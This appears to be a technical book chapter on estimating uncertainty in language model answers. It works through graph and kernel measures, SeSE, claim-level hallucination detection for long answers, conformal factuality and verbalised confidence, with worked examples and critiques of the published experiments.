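Lin and colleagues tried three measures of similarity. The first is word overlap, the number of distinct words that two answers share divided by the number of distinct words in the two answers combined. The other two use an NLI model. One is the probability that one answer entails the other, and the other is 1 minus the probability that one answer contradicts the other. The NLI probabilities can depend on the order of the two answers, so the researchers average the results for both orders. The similarity between answers *i* and *j* is written *w*ᵢⱼ, and every answer has a similarity of 1 with itself.

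The entailment probability worked best, and the choice of similarity affected the results more than the choice of formula. One question was why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating. The ten sampled answers included "There's no cure", "a large flock of birds" and "Soldiers returning from battle". Hardly any of these answers contradict one another, so the contradiction-based similarity gave low uncertainty even though most of them were poor. Few entail one another either, so the entailment-based similarity gave high uncertainty.

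### Degree, eigenvalues and eccentricity

The degree of a node is the sum of its similarities to all *N* samples, including itself. The degree measure of uncertainty is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs:

$$U_{\text{Deg}} = 1 - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_{ij}$$

If ten samples form clusters of 6, 3 and 1, and similarity is 1 within a cluster and 0 between clusters, the measure is 1 − (36 + 9 + 1)/100 = 0.54. This is the chance that two samples picked at random, with repeats allowed, differ in meaning.

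With all-or-nothing similarity, the seven clusters of lupus answers give a degree measure of 0.82. With graded similarity, calculated as the number of organs two answers share divided by the number of distinct organs mentioned in either, the measure falls to 0.35.

A node's degree divided by *N* also gives a confidence for that answer. With all-or-nothing similarity, it is the share of samples that agree with the answer. In another question from Zhao and colleagues, five of ten samples correctly named the balance sheet as the financial statement that involves all aspects of the accounting equation, but the displayed answer, generated at low temperature, was "accounting equation". Comparing that answer with the samples would show that none of them agreed with it.

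The eigenvalue measure estimates the number of distinct meanings. It starts from a matrix called the normalised graph Laplacian,

$$L = I - D^{-1/2}WD^{-1/2}$$

where *W* holds the similarities, *D* holds the degrees on its diagonal and *I* is the identity matrix. The eigenvalues λ of *L* describe how the graph falls into groups, and the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no links between them. The measure is

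$$U_{\text{EigV}} = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \max(0,\, 1-\lambda_k)$$

For clusters of 6, 3 and 1 answers with all-or-nothing similarity, three eigenvalues are 0 and seven are 1, so the measure is 3. With graded similarity, the measure can be fractional. Two answers with similarity *s* give 2/(1 + *s*), which is 2 for unrelated answers (*s* = 0), 1.33 when *s* = 0.5 and 1 for identical answers (*s* = 1). Lin and colleagues report a value slightly above 2 for a question about which band Dave Gilmore and Roger Waters belonged to. They report almost 6 for a question about what killed the singer Kathleen Ferrier, where the answers varied much more.

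Eccentricity uses the eigenvectors of the same matrix. The eigenvectors for the *k* smallest eigenvalues supply *k* coordinates for each answer, so similar answers lie close together. If **v**ⱼ is the position of answer *j* and **v̄** is the average position, then

$$U_{\text{Ecc}} = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \lVert \mathbf{v}_j - \bar{\mathbf{v}} \rVert^2}$$

An answer's confidence is the negative of its distance from the average position. With three coordinates, the answers in the cluster of six lie 0.26 from the average position, those in the cluster of three lie 0.48 away, and the lone answer lies 0.95 away.

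The table compares the measures for all-or-nothing similarity, with *k* equal to the number of clusters.

| Cluster sizes | Discrete semantic entropy (nats) | Degree | Eigenvalue | Eccentricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 8, 1, 1 | 0.639 | 0.34 | 3 | 1.41 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.898 | 0.54 | 3 | 1.41 |
| 4, 3, 3 | 1.089 | 0.66 | 3 | 1.41 |
| ten clusters of 1 | 2.303 | 0.90 | 10 | 3.00 |

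In this special case, the eigenvalue and eccentricity measures depend only on the number of clusters, so they give the same score to a model that repeats one answer eight times in ten and to a model whose answers split almost evenly three ways.

Lin and colleagues tested the measures on three sets of questions with four models, drawing 20 samples per question. When LLaMA 13B answered trivia questions, its accuracy without abstention was 0.61. The AURAC was 0.853 for degree, 0.850 for eigenvalues and 0.847 for eccentricity, compared with 0.792 for white-box semantic entropy, 0.788 for a plain count of clusters and 0.870 for a perfect ranking. Answering only the half of the questions with the lowest degree measure raised accuracy from 62% to around 90%. With Llama 2 on the same questions, however, semantic entropy scored 0.940, higher than the three graph measures at about 0.931.

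### Kernel language entropy

The degree measure averages all the similarities, so it discards information about which answers are similar to which. Kernel language entropy keeps more of this information by computing an entropy from the whole similarity matrix. In *Kernel Language Entropy*, Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) motivate the method with an example in which two models each give ten answers to a question about which scientists contributed to probability theory. Both sets of answers form three clusters with the same probabilities, so their semantic entropies are equal. But the second model's clusters are closer in meaning, so the researchers argue that its uncertainty should be lower.

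The method treats similarity as a channel for heat. Suppose some heat starts at one node and flows along the links for a time *t*, faster where the similarity is higher. The amounts that reach each node from each starting point form a matrix called the heat kernel:

$$K = e^{-tL}, \qquad L = D - W$$

This Laplacian lacks the normalisation that Lin and colleagues use. Rescaling *K* so that every diagonal entry is 1/*N* makes its eigenvalues add up to 1, and the score is their entropy, known in quantum physics as the von Neumann entropy:

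$$KLE = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i$$

Suppose ten answers form clusters of 6, 3 and 1, with no similarity between clusters. Heat then never leaves the cluster where it starts. After a long time it has spread evenly within each cluster, the only non-zero eigenvalues are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the score is 0.898, the same as discrete semantic entropy. The score is 1.06 at *t* = 1 and 2.05 at *t* = 0.3. Even ten identical answers score 1.30 at *t* = 0.3, because the heat has not had time to spread evenly.

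By contrast, if *t* is large and every pair of answers has some similarity, heat spreads through the whole graph and the score approaches zero for every question. Nikitin and colleagues therefore choose *t* either by testing it on labelled questions or by adding links to an artificial graph and rejecting values at which the entropy collapses too soon. LM-Polygraph's public implementation, `lm_polygraph.estimators.kernel_language_entropy`, also works with text-only models and sets *t* to 0.3 by default. It adds its own normalising and scaling options, and its scores are not comparable with the figures above.

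Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, object that von Neumann entropy fixes the balance between common and rare meanings. They let an answer belong partly to several groups and replace the entropy with Rényi entropy, which has an adjustable order α:

$$H_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\ln \sum_i \lambda_i^{\alpha}$$

Higher orders give more weight to the dominant meanings. If the eigenvalues are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, order 0 gives ln 3, which depends only on the number of meanings. As the order approaches 1, the result approaches the ordinary entropy, 0.898. Order 2 gives −ln 0.46, or 0.78, where 0.46 is 1 minus the degree measure. The cluster count, semantic entropy and the degree measure are thus closely related, and differ mainly in how much weight they give to rare meanings.

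### Semantic nearest neighbour entropy

Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, were concerned about longer answers. In their tests, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 4.1 words per answer and Llama 2 7B only 2.3. Longer answers formed more clusters, and once every answer has a cluster to itself, discrete semantic entropy takes its maximum value whatever the answers are. Their alternative, semantic nearest neighbour entropy, works directly on the similarities:

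$$SNNE = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp\left(\frac{w_{ij}}{\tau}\right)$$

For each answer, the inner sum adds up the exponentials of its similarities to all the samples. The exponential gives close neighbours extra weight, and τ controls how much. Scores are usually negative, and values nearer zero mean more uncertainty. With all-or-nothing similarity and τ = 1, ten identical answers score −3.30, clusters of 6, 3 and 1 score −2.87, and ten unrelated answers score −2.46. Setting the exponential term to 1/*N* for pairs in the same cluster and to 0 for all others turns the formula into discrete semantic entropy.

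The default similarity measure is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that two answers share in the same order and divides its length by the length of the answers. So the method compares wording, despite its name. It fails on the sotorasib sentences just as counting shared words does, giving 0.86 to the pair that contradict each other and 0.43 to the pair that agree. Nguyen and colleagues asked for very short answers, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

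On five sets of questions, the new measure had a mean AUROC of 0.83 for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.79 for discrete semantic entropy. The three measures of Lin and colleagues scored between 0.79 and 0.80, and the text-only version of kernel language entropy scored 0.78. Graded similarity from an NLI model therefore brought almost no benefit over discrete semantic entropy in this test. The new measure was also ahead for the five other models, by 0.01 to 0.04.

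However, the formula probably does not explain the gain. When τ is large, the score ranks questions almost exactly as average ROUGE-L similarity does. Nguyen and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.834 for their measure at τ = 100 on Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, but only 0.75 for an existing baseline that averages the same word overlap. Two nearly identical rankings can't have such different AUROCs, so some other difference in the calculation must be responsible. The grading also favours measures of wording, because it marked an answer correct if it shared enough words with the reference. An unusual phrasing could therefore both raise the uncertainty score and cause a right answer to be marked wrong.

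### How SeSE turns answers into a tree

Kernel language entropy and semantic nearest neighbour entropy summarise similarities between answers without sorting the answers into groups, whereas semantic structural entropy (SeSE) sorts the answers into nested groups. SeSE, by Zhao and colleagues, appeared at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) in August 2026.

For each ordered pair of answers, an NLI model receives the question with both answers and returns probabilities of entailment, neutrality and contradiction. The weight of the link from *i* to *j* is

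$$W(i,j) = p_{\text{entail}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_{\text{neutral}}$$

SeSE links one answer to another with a weight of 1 if the first certainly entails the second, and 0.5 if the relation is neutral. It adds no link if the answers contradict each other. Unlike the measures above, SeSE weights each direction separately. In the earlier BSkyB example, the full date entails the year, so the link from the full date to the year has a weight of 1. The year is compatible with the full date but does not entail it, so the reverse link has a weight of 0.5. SeSE therefore links these answers fairly strongly, whereas two-way entailment separated them.

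The next step is a random walk. A walker at one answer moves to another with a probability proportional to the weight of the link:

$$P(i,j) = \frac{W(i,j)}{\sum_{k} W(i,k)}$$

Over many steps, the share of time the walker spends at each answer settles at a fixed value. These shares form the stationary distribution, π, which is higher for answers that many others lead to.

SeSE then builds what its creators call an encoding tree. The root contains all the answers, each leaf contains one and the layers between hold groups. Every node α below the root contributes

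$$H(\alpha) = -\frac{g_\alpha}{\operatorname{vol}(G)}\,\log_2\frac{V_\alpha}{V_{\text{parent}}}$$

where *V*_α is the share of time that the walker spends in that group, *V*_parent is the same for the group one layer up and *g*_α is the rate at which the walker enters α from outside. The factor vol(*G*) sets the scale. The SeSE score is the sum of these contributions for the tree that makes the sum smallest, subject to a maximum height *K*.

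The sum measures how compactly one could record the walker's route. Recording each move into a small group takes many bits, but a walker inside a tight group rarely leaves it, so the record contains few such moves. The record is therefore short when the answers divide neatly into groups and subgroups.

A greedy algorithm searches for the tree:

1. Place every answer directly under the root.
2. Find the two neighbouring nodes whose merger into one group lowers the sum most, and merge them. Repeat while this helps.
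3. When no merger helps, find the best pair of groups to combine under a new parent. This keeps both groups intact and adds a layer.
4. Stop when neither operation lowers the sum or the tree reaches height *K*.

Because the algorithm takes the best available step each time, it can miss the best tree overall.

### Does nesting mean less uncertainty?

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the idea with two models, each with answers that form three groups. Two of the first model's groups belong to a broader group about "greening", and SeSE gives that model a lower score than the second. They interpret the lower score to mean that the first model is more certain that greening is an excellent solution.

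Suppose six answers form three pairs, A, B and C, and the two answers in each pair mean the same. In the flat case, every link between different pairs has a weight of 0.25. In the nested case, the links between A and B have a weight of 0.5, and the links from either to C have a weight of 0.125. The average similarity is the same in both cases, so the degree measure is 0.5 for both. The semantic entropy is also the same, at 1.10 nats, but SeSE differs. The table gives the sum at each stage of the algorithm, with vol(*G*) set to 1.

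| Stage | Flat | Nested |
|---|---|---|
| Six separate answers | 2.585 | 2.561 |
| Three pairs | 1.792 | 1.756 |
| A and B combined under one parent | 1.695 | 1.618 |

The lower score is right for some questions but not others. Suppose the question is how to cool a city in summer, and the three pairs of answers propose street trees, green roofs and white roads. The model does lean towards planting, and trees and roofs may both be good answers. But if the question is where a person was born, and the pairs are Lyon, Marseille and Turin, at most two of the six answers can be right. The displayed answer is no more likely to be correct because two of the cities are in France. The same objection applies to kernel language entropy, which also lowers the score when rival answers are close in meaning.

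An ideal NLI model would partly prevent this mistake. It would label the three cities as contradictory, so all the links between them would have a weight of zero and the nesting would disappear. But it would also label the three cooling proposals as neutral towards each other, since a city could adopt all of them, and their useful nesting would disappear too. This happens because entailment measures logical relations rather than closeness of topic. SeSE's weights are best suited to answers that differ in how much detail they give, such as a year and a full date, where one answer entails the other.

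### The missing scale and the theorem

The factor vol(*G*) is more important than it looks because the random walk removes all information about how high the similarities are. It does this by dividing each link's weight by the total weight leaving its node. If four answers are identical, the walker moves from any one of them to each of the other three with a probability of one third, and these probabilities stay the same if the four are all neutral towards each other, even though every weight halves.

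Zhao and colleagues define vol(*G*) as the sum of the weighted links into and out of every node, without stating whether this means the original or the normalised weights. Their formula for a tree with one layer requires vol(*G*) to be 1. The two interpretations lead to very different scores for four answers and a tree of at most two layers:

| Four answers | vol(*G*) = 1 | vol(*G*) from original weights |
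|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1.67 | 0.069 |
| Two identical pairs that contradict each other | 1.00 | 0.125 |
| All neutral towards each other | 1.67 | 0.139 |

With the original weights, full agreement gets the lowest uncertainty score, as it should, but with vol(*G*) = 1 it scores higher than an even split between contradictory answers. Anyone who implements SeSE from the paper should use the original weights and check that identical answers get the lowest score. This choice does not affect the nested example, because the total weight is the same in both cases.

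The same point limits the theorem that SeSE generalises semantic entropy. The proof starts from an existing clustering and builds a new graph with one node per cluster. A random walk on this graph moves from any node to a given cluster with probability equal to that cluster's share of the samples. Its stationary distribution is therefore those shares, such as 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the score of a one-layer tree is their entropy.

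The theorem does not apply to SeSE as used in practice, because SeSE builds its graph from individual answers. If ten answers are identical, the walker spends equal time at each, so the one-layer formula gives log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, its highest possible value, even though semantic entropy is zero. The theorem shows that the formula can reproduce semantic entropy on a graph designed for the purpose, but not that SeSE contains all the information in semantic entropy on real answers or that it detects more errors.

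### SeSE on short answers

That second claim is based on experiments with four open models and five sets of questions, covering biomedicine, Google searches, Wikipedia facts, elementary mathematics and trivia. Each run used 300 test questions. Zhao and colleagues drew ten samples per question at a temperature of 1, and GPT-5-mini graded a separate low-temperature answer by comparing it with the reference answer. Its grades matched those of two people about 94% of the time on 500 questions that they also graded. The table shows the mean AUROC over the five sets. SelfCheckGPT, one of the comparison methods, checks whether the other samples support an answer.

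| Model | Semantic entropy | Kernel language entropy | SelfCheckGPT | P(True) | SeSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

SeSE had the highest mean for every model, but its lead over the next best method was only 0.01 to 0.03. It scored lower than other methods on some question sets. SelfCheckGPT did better on elementary mathematics with Llama-3.1-8B (0.78 to 0.72) and Qwen-3-30B (0.89 to 0.88), and on trivia with Qwen-3-30B (0.86 to 0.79). P(True), a white-box method, also scored higher than SeSE with Qwen-3-30B on mathematics (0.90 to 0.88) and trivia (0.84 to 0.79). Semantic graph density, another method that uses a graph of answers, scored higher than SeSE on Google searches with Qwen-3-4B (0.83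 to 0.81).

The researchers repeated each test five times with different random seeds and found that SeSE outperformed each competing method significantly more often than not. They did not generate new answers for the repeats, so the spread between runs leaves out the variation that new samples would add. They also refer to averages over five models, although the results cover four.

It is also unclear how well the comparison isolates the value of the tree. According to one passage, SeSE used the same small NLI model as kernel language entropy, but according to the next, it used GPT-5-mini for entailment, as semantic entropy did. If SeSE and semantic entropy used different models to compare answers, part of the gap between them may come from that difference. The best tree height was 2 on two question sets and 3 on the other three, so an operator would need labelled questions to choose it.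 McCabe and colleagues complain more broadly that extensions of semantic entropy are harder to interpret and add settings to tune.

The largest improvement over semantic entropy, from 0.55 to 0.72, came on elementary mathematics with Llama-3.1-8B. A score of 0.55 is barely above chance, which is surprising because the answers are single numbers and easy to compare. Nguyen and colleagues tested the same model on the same question sets, and there semantic entropy averaged 0.79 and kernel language entropy scored 0.78. The corresponding scores here were 0.63 and 0.69, so the order of the two methods reversed.

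Differences between the two studies could explain this. Nguyen and colleagues showed the model five solved examples, asked for the shortest possible answers and graded them by word overlap. Zhao and colleagues asked for one-sentence answers, and their published samples from Llama-3.1-8B include fragments such as "the statement of cash", which are hard to compare by entailment. SeSE's advantage of 0.10 with that model may therefore come partly from handling untidy answers better. As of late 2026, there appears to be no independent test of whether SeSE keeps this advantage on cleaner answers.

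## Uncertainty claim by claim in long answers

The measures described so far give one score per question, which suits answers of a sentence or less. A biography or a summary of treatment options makes many claims, often some true and some false. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write short biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The biographies made 150 factual claims, of which 45 were false. At that rate, with about seven claims per biography, only about 8% of biographies would be entirely correct if errors were independent (0.7⁷). A system that withheld every biography containing an error would then withhold nearly all of them, along with most of the 105 true claims. Readers also can't use a single score for the whole text to find which sentence to check.

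Another problem with comparing whole paragraphs is that regenerated text differs in topic as well as in fact. Farquhar and colleagues found that if the model rewrites a sentence of a biography several times, it may describe the person's family in one version and their profession in the next. Semantic entropy would count this as disagreement, even though the model is uncertain about which fact comes next, not about the facts themselves. Methods for long answers therefore score each sentence or claim separately.

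### Checking each sentence against other samples

SelfCheckGPT, one of the methods that Zhao and colleagues compared with SeSE, was designed for passages. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, generate the answer to be checked at a temperature of 0, then draw 20 more answers to the same prompt at a temperature of 1. In the most accurate version, a second LLM reads each sample and judges whether it supports a given sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and any other reply as 0.5. The score for sentence *i* is the average of these values *x* over the *N* samples:

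$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^{\,n}$$

A score of 0 means that every sample supports the sentence, and a score of 1 means that none does.

The researchers also tried four other ways to compare a sentence with the samples. One uses an NLI model to estimate the probability that a sample contradicts the sentence. Another finds the most similar sentence in each sample. A third generates multiple-choice questions about the passage and checks whether the samples lead to the same answers. The simplest finds the word in the sentence that appears least often across the samples, since a name or date that appears only once is probably invented.

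For the test, GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, containing 1,908 sentences. Human annotators judged 27% of the sentences accurate, 33% partly wrong and 40% entirely wrong. Manakul and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100 for a perfect ranking. For random scores, it equals the percentage of sentences in the category being detected.

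| Method | Finding inaccurate sentences | Finding accurate sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 73.0 | 27.0 |
| GPT-3's token probabilities (best version for each task) | 87.5 | 54.0 |
| Rarest word | 85.6 | 58.5 |
| NLI model | 92.5 | 66.1 |
| Second LLM | 93.4 | 67.1 |

Some of the errors were easy to find because 32 of the 238 passages were completely invented. With these excluded, the second LLM scored 53.2 at finding sentences that were entirely wrong, compared with 29.7 for random scores. Checking the same sentences against the opening paragraph of the Wikipedia article instead of the samples raised the score to 65.3, so agreement between samples is an imperfect substitute for a source.

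Manakul and colleagues acknowledge that a single sentence can mix true and false information. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72% of the individual claims were correct but only 46% of the sentences were. Removing every faulty sentence would also remove the true claims in those sentences. Later methods therefore have an LLM first split the answer into claims, each a short statement that makes sense on its own.

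### Four claims and five samples

Suppose a model writes this about an invented chemist: "Ada Holm was a chemist. She was born in Bergen in 1921 and taught at the University of Oslo." The text makes four claims. For each claim, the table shows the corresponding detail from each of five further samples, or a dash if the sample omits it.

| Claim | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 | Sample 5 | Support |
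|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was a chemist | chemist | chemist | chemist | chemist | chemist | 5/5 |
| She was born in Bergen | Bergen | Bergen | Bergen | – | Bergen | 4/5 |
| She taught at the University of Oslo | – | Oslo | – | – | Oslo | 2/5 |
| She was born in 1921 | 1921 | 1924 | 1926 | 1923 | 1928 | 1/5 |

If the system keeps only claims that at least three samples support, the edited answer is "Ada Holm was a chemist who was born in Bergen." The system drops the year because the samples disagree about it, and the university because three samples leave it out. No sample names a different university, so that claim may well be true but too minor to appear in every biography.

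Counting contradictions instead would keep the Oslo claim, since no sample contradicts it. But it would also keep any invented detail that appears only in the original answer. Bouchard and colleagues compared the two approaches on ten combinations of model and question set, using probabilities from an NLI model. Support ranked the claims better than absence of contradiction in all ten. They also found that using more than five samples brought almost no improvement.

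### Turning claims into questions

A direct question avoids the problem of missing topics, because every fresh answer then addresses the same point. Farquhar and colleagues used this approach for their biographies:

1. An LLM splits the biography into claims.
2. For each claim, an LLM writes six questions that the claim could answer.
3. The original model gives three short, fresh answers to each question. It sees the biography up to that point but not the claim.
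4. The method groups the three answers and the original claim by meaning, and computes their discrete semantic entropy.
5. The claim's score is the average entropy over its six questions.

Suppose one question is "Where did Ada Holm teach?" If all three fresh answers are Oslo, they match the original claim and the entropy is zero. If all three are Bergen, they form one cluster and the original claim forms another, so the entropy is 0.56 nats. The maximum, when all four differ, is 1.39. GPT-4 sometimes declined to answer, so the researchers assigned the maximum whenever more than half of the answers contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available".

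This score separated true from false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true. It also had a higher AUROC and AURAC than a text-only version of P(True), which asked GPT-4 ten times whether a claim was true and took the share of "yes" replies. However, P(True) was slightly more accurate once the system rejected more than about 20% of the claims. The test was small, with only 45 false claims about 21 people. The method also required many model calls, with 18 new answers per claim, or about 130 per biography, plus the calls to write questions and compare answers.

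The researchers name question writing as the main source of errors. Bouchard and colleagues give the example of the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor. Asking for her profession does not work, because she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so a model that knows this may give a different correct answer each time. The question "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" contains the answer it is meant to test. A longer claim that lists all five professions would allow a question with one complete answer. Splitting text into very small claims therefore helps a method that counts support but makes good questions harder to write.

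### Linking claims to samples in a graph

*Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs* (Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) returns to counting support but uses more of the pattern in the table. It treats each claim and each sample as a node, and links a claim to every sample that entails it. A claim's degree, the number of links it has, is its support count. Other measures also use the rest of the graph. For example, a claim's closeness is higher when the paths from it to the other nodes are shorter. If two claims each have support from two samples, the one whose samples also support many other claims will have the higher closeness.

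Bouchard and colleagues tested whether this extra information helps. Five models from OpenAI, Google and Meta wrote 500 biographies each and answered 400 prompts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. An LLM graded the claims against Wikipedia. The table shows AUROC averaged over the five models, using the best version of each method for each model.

| Method | Biographies | Science and geography |
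|---|---|---|
| Support from samples | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Graph measures | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Questions about each claim | 0.63 | 0.57 |

The graph measures only tied with plain support, even though the comparison used the best of five graph measures for each model, chosen after the results were known. Measuring plain support for an answer with 25 claims and ten samples takes 250 comparisons. The graph measures take more computation because an LLM must also split every sample into claims and merge the duplicates. On this evidence, plain support is the better default.

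### SeSE on 7,407 claims

Zhao and colleagues reached a very different ranking. They had DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini-3-Flash write biographies, as well as paragraphs about obscure subjects from the PopQA question set, without search or other tools. GPT-5-mini split the answers into claims. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 then labelled each claim against Wikipedia, and people decided the cases where the two disagreed. Of the 7,407 claims, 28% of DeepSeek's and 25% of Gemini's were false on average. The table shows the AUROC of three methods.

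| Model and subject | SeSE | Discrete semantic entropy | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, biographies | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, PopQA | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, biographies | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, PopQA | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.65 |

Discrete semantic entropy here means the method that turns claims into questions. It came a close second for Zhao and colleagues but last for Bouchard and colleagues. The number of questions may explain part of the difference. Bouchard and colleagues wrote only one per claim, while Zhao and colleagues followed the original method, which uses six.

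The low scores for SelfCheckGPT are harder to explain. This version measures the share of samples that do not support a claim, apparently using the same GPT-5-mini judgements as SeSE's graph. Bouchard and colleagues found that this kind of measure did as well as any other. A graph can rank claims better than a count of its links, but a gain of 0.2 in AUROC from the same links is surprising and needs an independent test.

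SeSE's formula for claims is also puzzling. SeSE builds an encoding tree over the graph of claims and samples, using the same terms as for short answers, but a claim's score adds up only the terms for the nodes on the path from the root to that claim. Zhao and colleagues intend well-supported claims to have low scores. But a random walker seldom enters a claim that has few links, so the rate of entry, *g*_α, is small and the score is low. With a one-layer tree and vol(*G*) set to 1, the claims about Ada Holm score as follows:

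| Claim | Support | SeSE |
|---|---|---|
| Chemist | 5/5 | 0.47 |
| Born in Bergen | 4/5 | 0.43 |
| Taught at Oslo | 2/5 | 0.30 |
| Born in 1921 | 1/5 | 0.19 |

This reverses the intended order. Adding a second layer changes the figures, but the birth year still has the lowest score. A claim with no support scores zero, the lowest possible uncertainty. An AUROC above 0.8 would be very unlikely if the method ranked claims this way, so the code behind the published results probably differs from the printed formula.

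### Removing weak claims or making them vaguer

Claim scores allow partial abstention, in which the system removes or weakens doubtful claims and returns the rest. Bouchard and colleagues tested removal with a method they call uncertainty-aware decoding, which drops claims that score below a threshold and has an LLM write a new answer from those that remain. When they removed the lower-scoring half of the claims in biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy rose from 72% to about 90%. The 90% figure appears to describe the retained claims, so it would not include errors the LLM introduces when rewriting them.

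About 72 of every 100 original claims were true. The system kept 50, of which about 45 were true, so it removed about 23 of the 28 false claims and 27 of the 72 true ones. The true claims it removed were probably more often details than basic facts, because samples tend to agree on basic facts and differ on details. A user who asked when Ada Holm was born might be left with only "Ada Holm was a chemist", which is likely to be true but doesn't answer the question.

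Making a claim vaguer can preserve some of its information. Only one sample gives 1921 as Holm's year of birth, but all five give a year in the 1920s, so the edited answer can become "Ada Holm was a chemist who was born in Bergen in the 1920s." That might be useful to a historian, but not to an official who needs the exact year for a form.

The choice of threshold remains. Bouchard and colleagues found that most claim scores were at best moderately calibrated, so support from four samples out of five does not mean an 80% chance of being true. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, instead choose the threshold from answers with known errors. Their method, conformal factuality, makes an answer less specific until it meets a target for correctness. When the system does this by removing claims, the procedure works as follows:

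1. Collect answers to typical questions, split them into claims, score each claim and label it true or false.
2. For each answer, find the score of its best-supported false claim. The system would have to remove every claim up to and including that score to leave only true ones.
3. Sort these scores from lowest to highest, with answers that contain no false claims at the bottom. For 99 answers and a target of 90%, take the 90th score as the cut-off.
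4. In each new answer, remove all claims with support at or below the cut-off.

If the new questions come from the same source as the labelled ones, each edited answer has at least a 90% chance of containing no false claims. This guarantee is stronger than 90% of claims being true, because a single false claim makes the whole answer fail. The 90% is an average over questions, so it may not hold for a particularly difficult topic.

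An empty answer contains no false claims, so the method can meet its target without being useful. This is a risk when models make consistent errors. Suppose 10 of the 99 labelled answers each contain a false claim with support from every sample. The 90th score is then full support, and the system must delete every claim from every new answer. The guarantee still holds, but the score can't separate these false claims from well-supported true ones. Evaluations should therefore report how many true claims remain, as well as how often the edited answers are correct.

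### Splitting errors, dependent claims and omissions

All claim-level methods depend on the LLM that splits the text into claims. Farquhar and colleagues agreed with how GPT-4 had split all of their biographies, but an example from Zhao and colleagues contains an apparent splitting error. DeepSeek-V3.1 correctly wrote that Danny Faure, a former president of Seychelles, had previously been Minister of Finance. This was extracted as a claim that he had been Minister of Environment, which was labeled false. A low score for this claim would lead the system to remove a correct statement from the answer.

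In the same example, the label "false" covers both errors and claims that Wikipedia does not clearly support. Four of the 13 claims about Faure have that label. One is the mistaken ministry, and another refers to an African Union post that does not exist. The other two, that he focused on economic reform and on social development as president, lack clear support in Wikipedia. Some of the claims counted as false in the 28% and 25% may therefore be true statements that Wikipedia does not confirm.

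Claims can also depend on one another. Suppose an answer states that a drug is safe for adults, except during pregnancy. If the splitter turns this into two claims and the system drops the second for lack of support, the remaining claim is more dangerous than the original. Deletion can also remove the reason for a conclusion but leave the conclusion in place. Keeping or dropping dependent claims together would avoid both problems, but it would remove more text.

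Dependence can also make a false claim look reliable. The question-based method gives the model the earlier part of the long answer before asking for new answers to its questions. If that text wrongly states that Ada Holm was born in Stockholm, the model may answer "Swedish" every time it is asked for her nationality, which would make the entropy zero. SelfCheckGPT and the graph methods generate each sample from the original prompt, so an error in the first answer cannot influence the others.

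Scoring the claims in an answer cannot detect what the answer omits. A summary of a drug's side effects can be entirely correct and still leave out the one that matters to the patient. Removing low-scoring claims makes such omissions more likely. Comparing the answer with other samples can reveal some of them. According to Bouchard and colleagues, the graph method of Jiang and colleagues collects the distinct claims from all the samples, so a system could notice a side effect that four out of five samples mention but the displayed answer does not. If every sample leaves out the side effect, only an outside source or an expert can identify the omission.

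## Confidence the model states about itself

The methods described so far infer uncertainty from how a model's answers vary, but a user can also prompt the model to state its confidence. This stated, or verbalised, confidence requires only the model's text output. The model can give it in the same response as the answer, which takes a few extra tokens instead of ten extra samples.

Stated confidence is a report that the model generates in the same way as the rest of its text, unlike disagreement among samples, which is observed in the model's behaviour. The two can conflict. For example, a model might give G12C as the target of sotorasib with 95% confidence and, when asked again, give G12D with 95% confidence. Stated confidence is more useful when the model makes the same error in every sample, because the model may still rate the answer as doubtful when asked to check it, even though the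 samples agree.

### Ways of asking

Wang and Zhang divide these reports into numbers and words. The table shows invented replies to the sotorasib question.

| What the user asks for | Reply | Confidence in G12C |
|---|---|---|
| One percentage | G12C, 90% | 0.90 |
| Several candidates | G12C, 70%; G12D, 30% | 0.70 |
| A full distribution | G12C, 62%; G12D, 20%; G12V, 5%; none of the above, 13% | 0.62 |
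| No number | "I believe the target is G12C." | Depends on the scale |

The user can have the model reason before it gives a percentage, in the hope that the reasoning exposes weaknesses in its answer. Asking for several candidate answers makes the model divide its confidence among them. If the user asks for a full probability distribution, the percentages must add up to 100%, and a "none of the above" option covers answers that the model failed to list.

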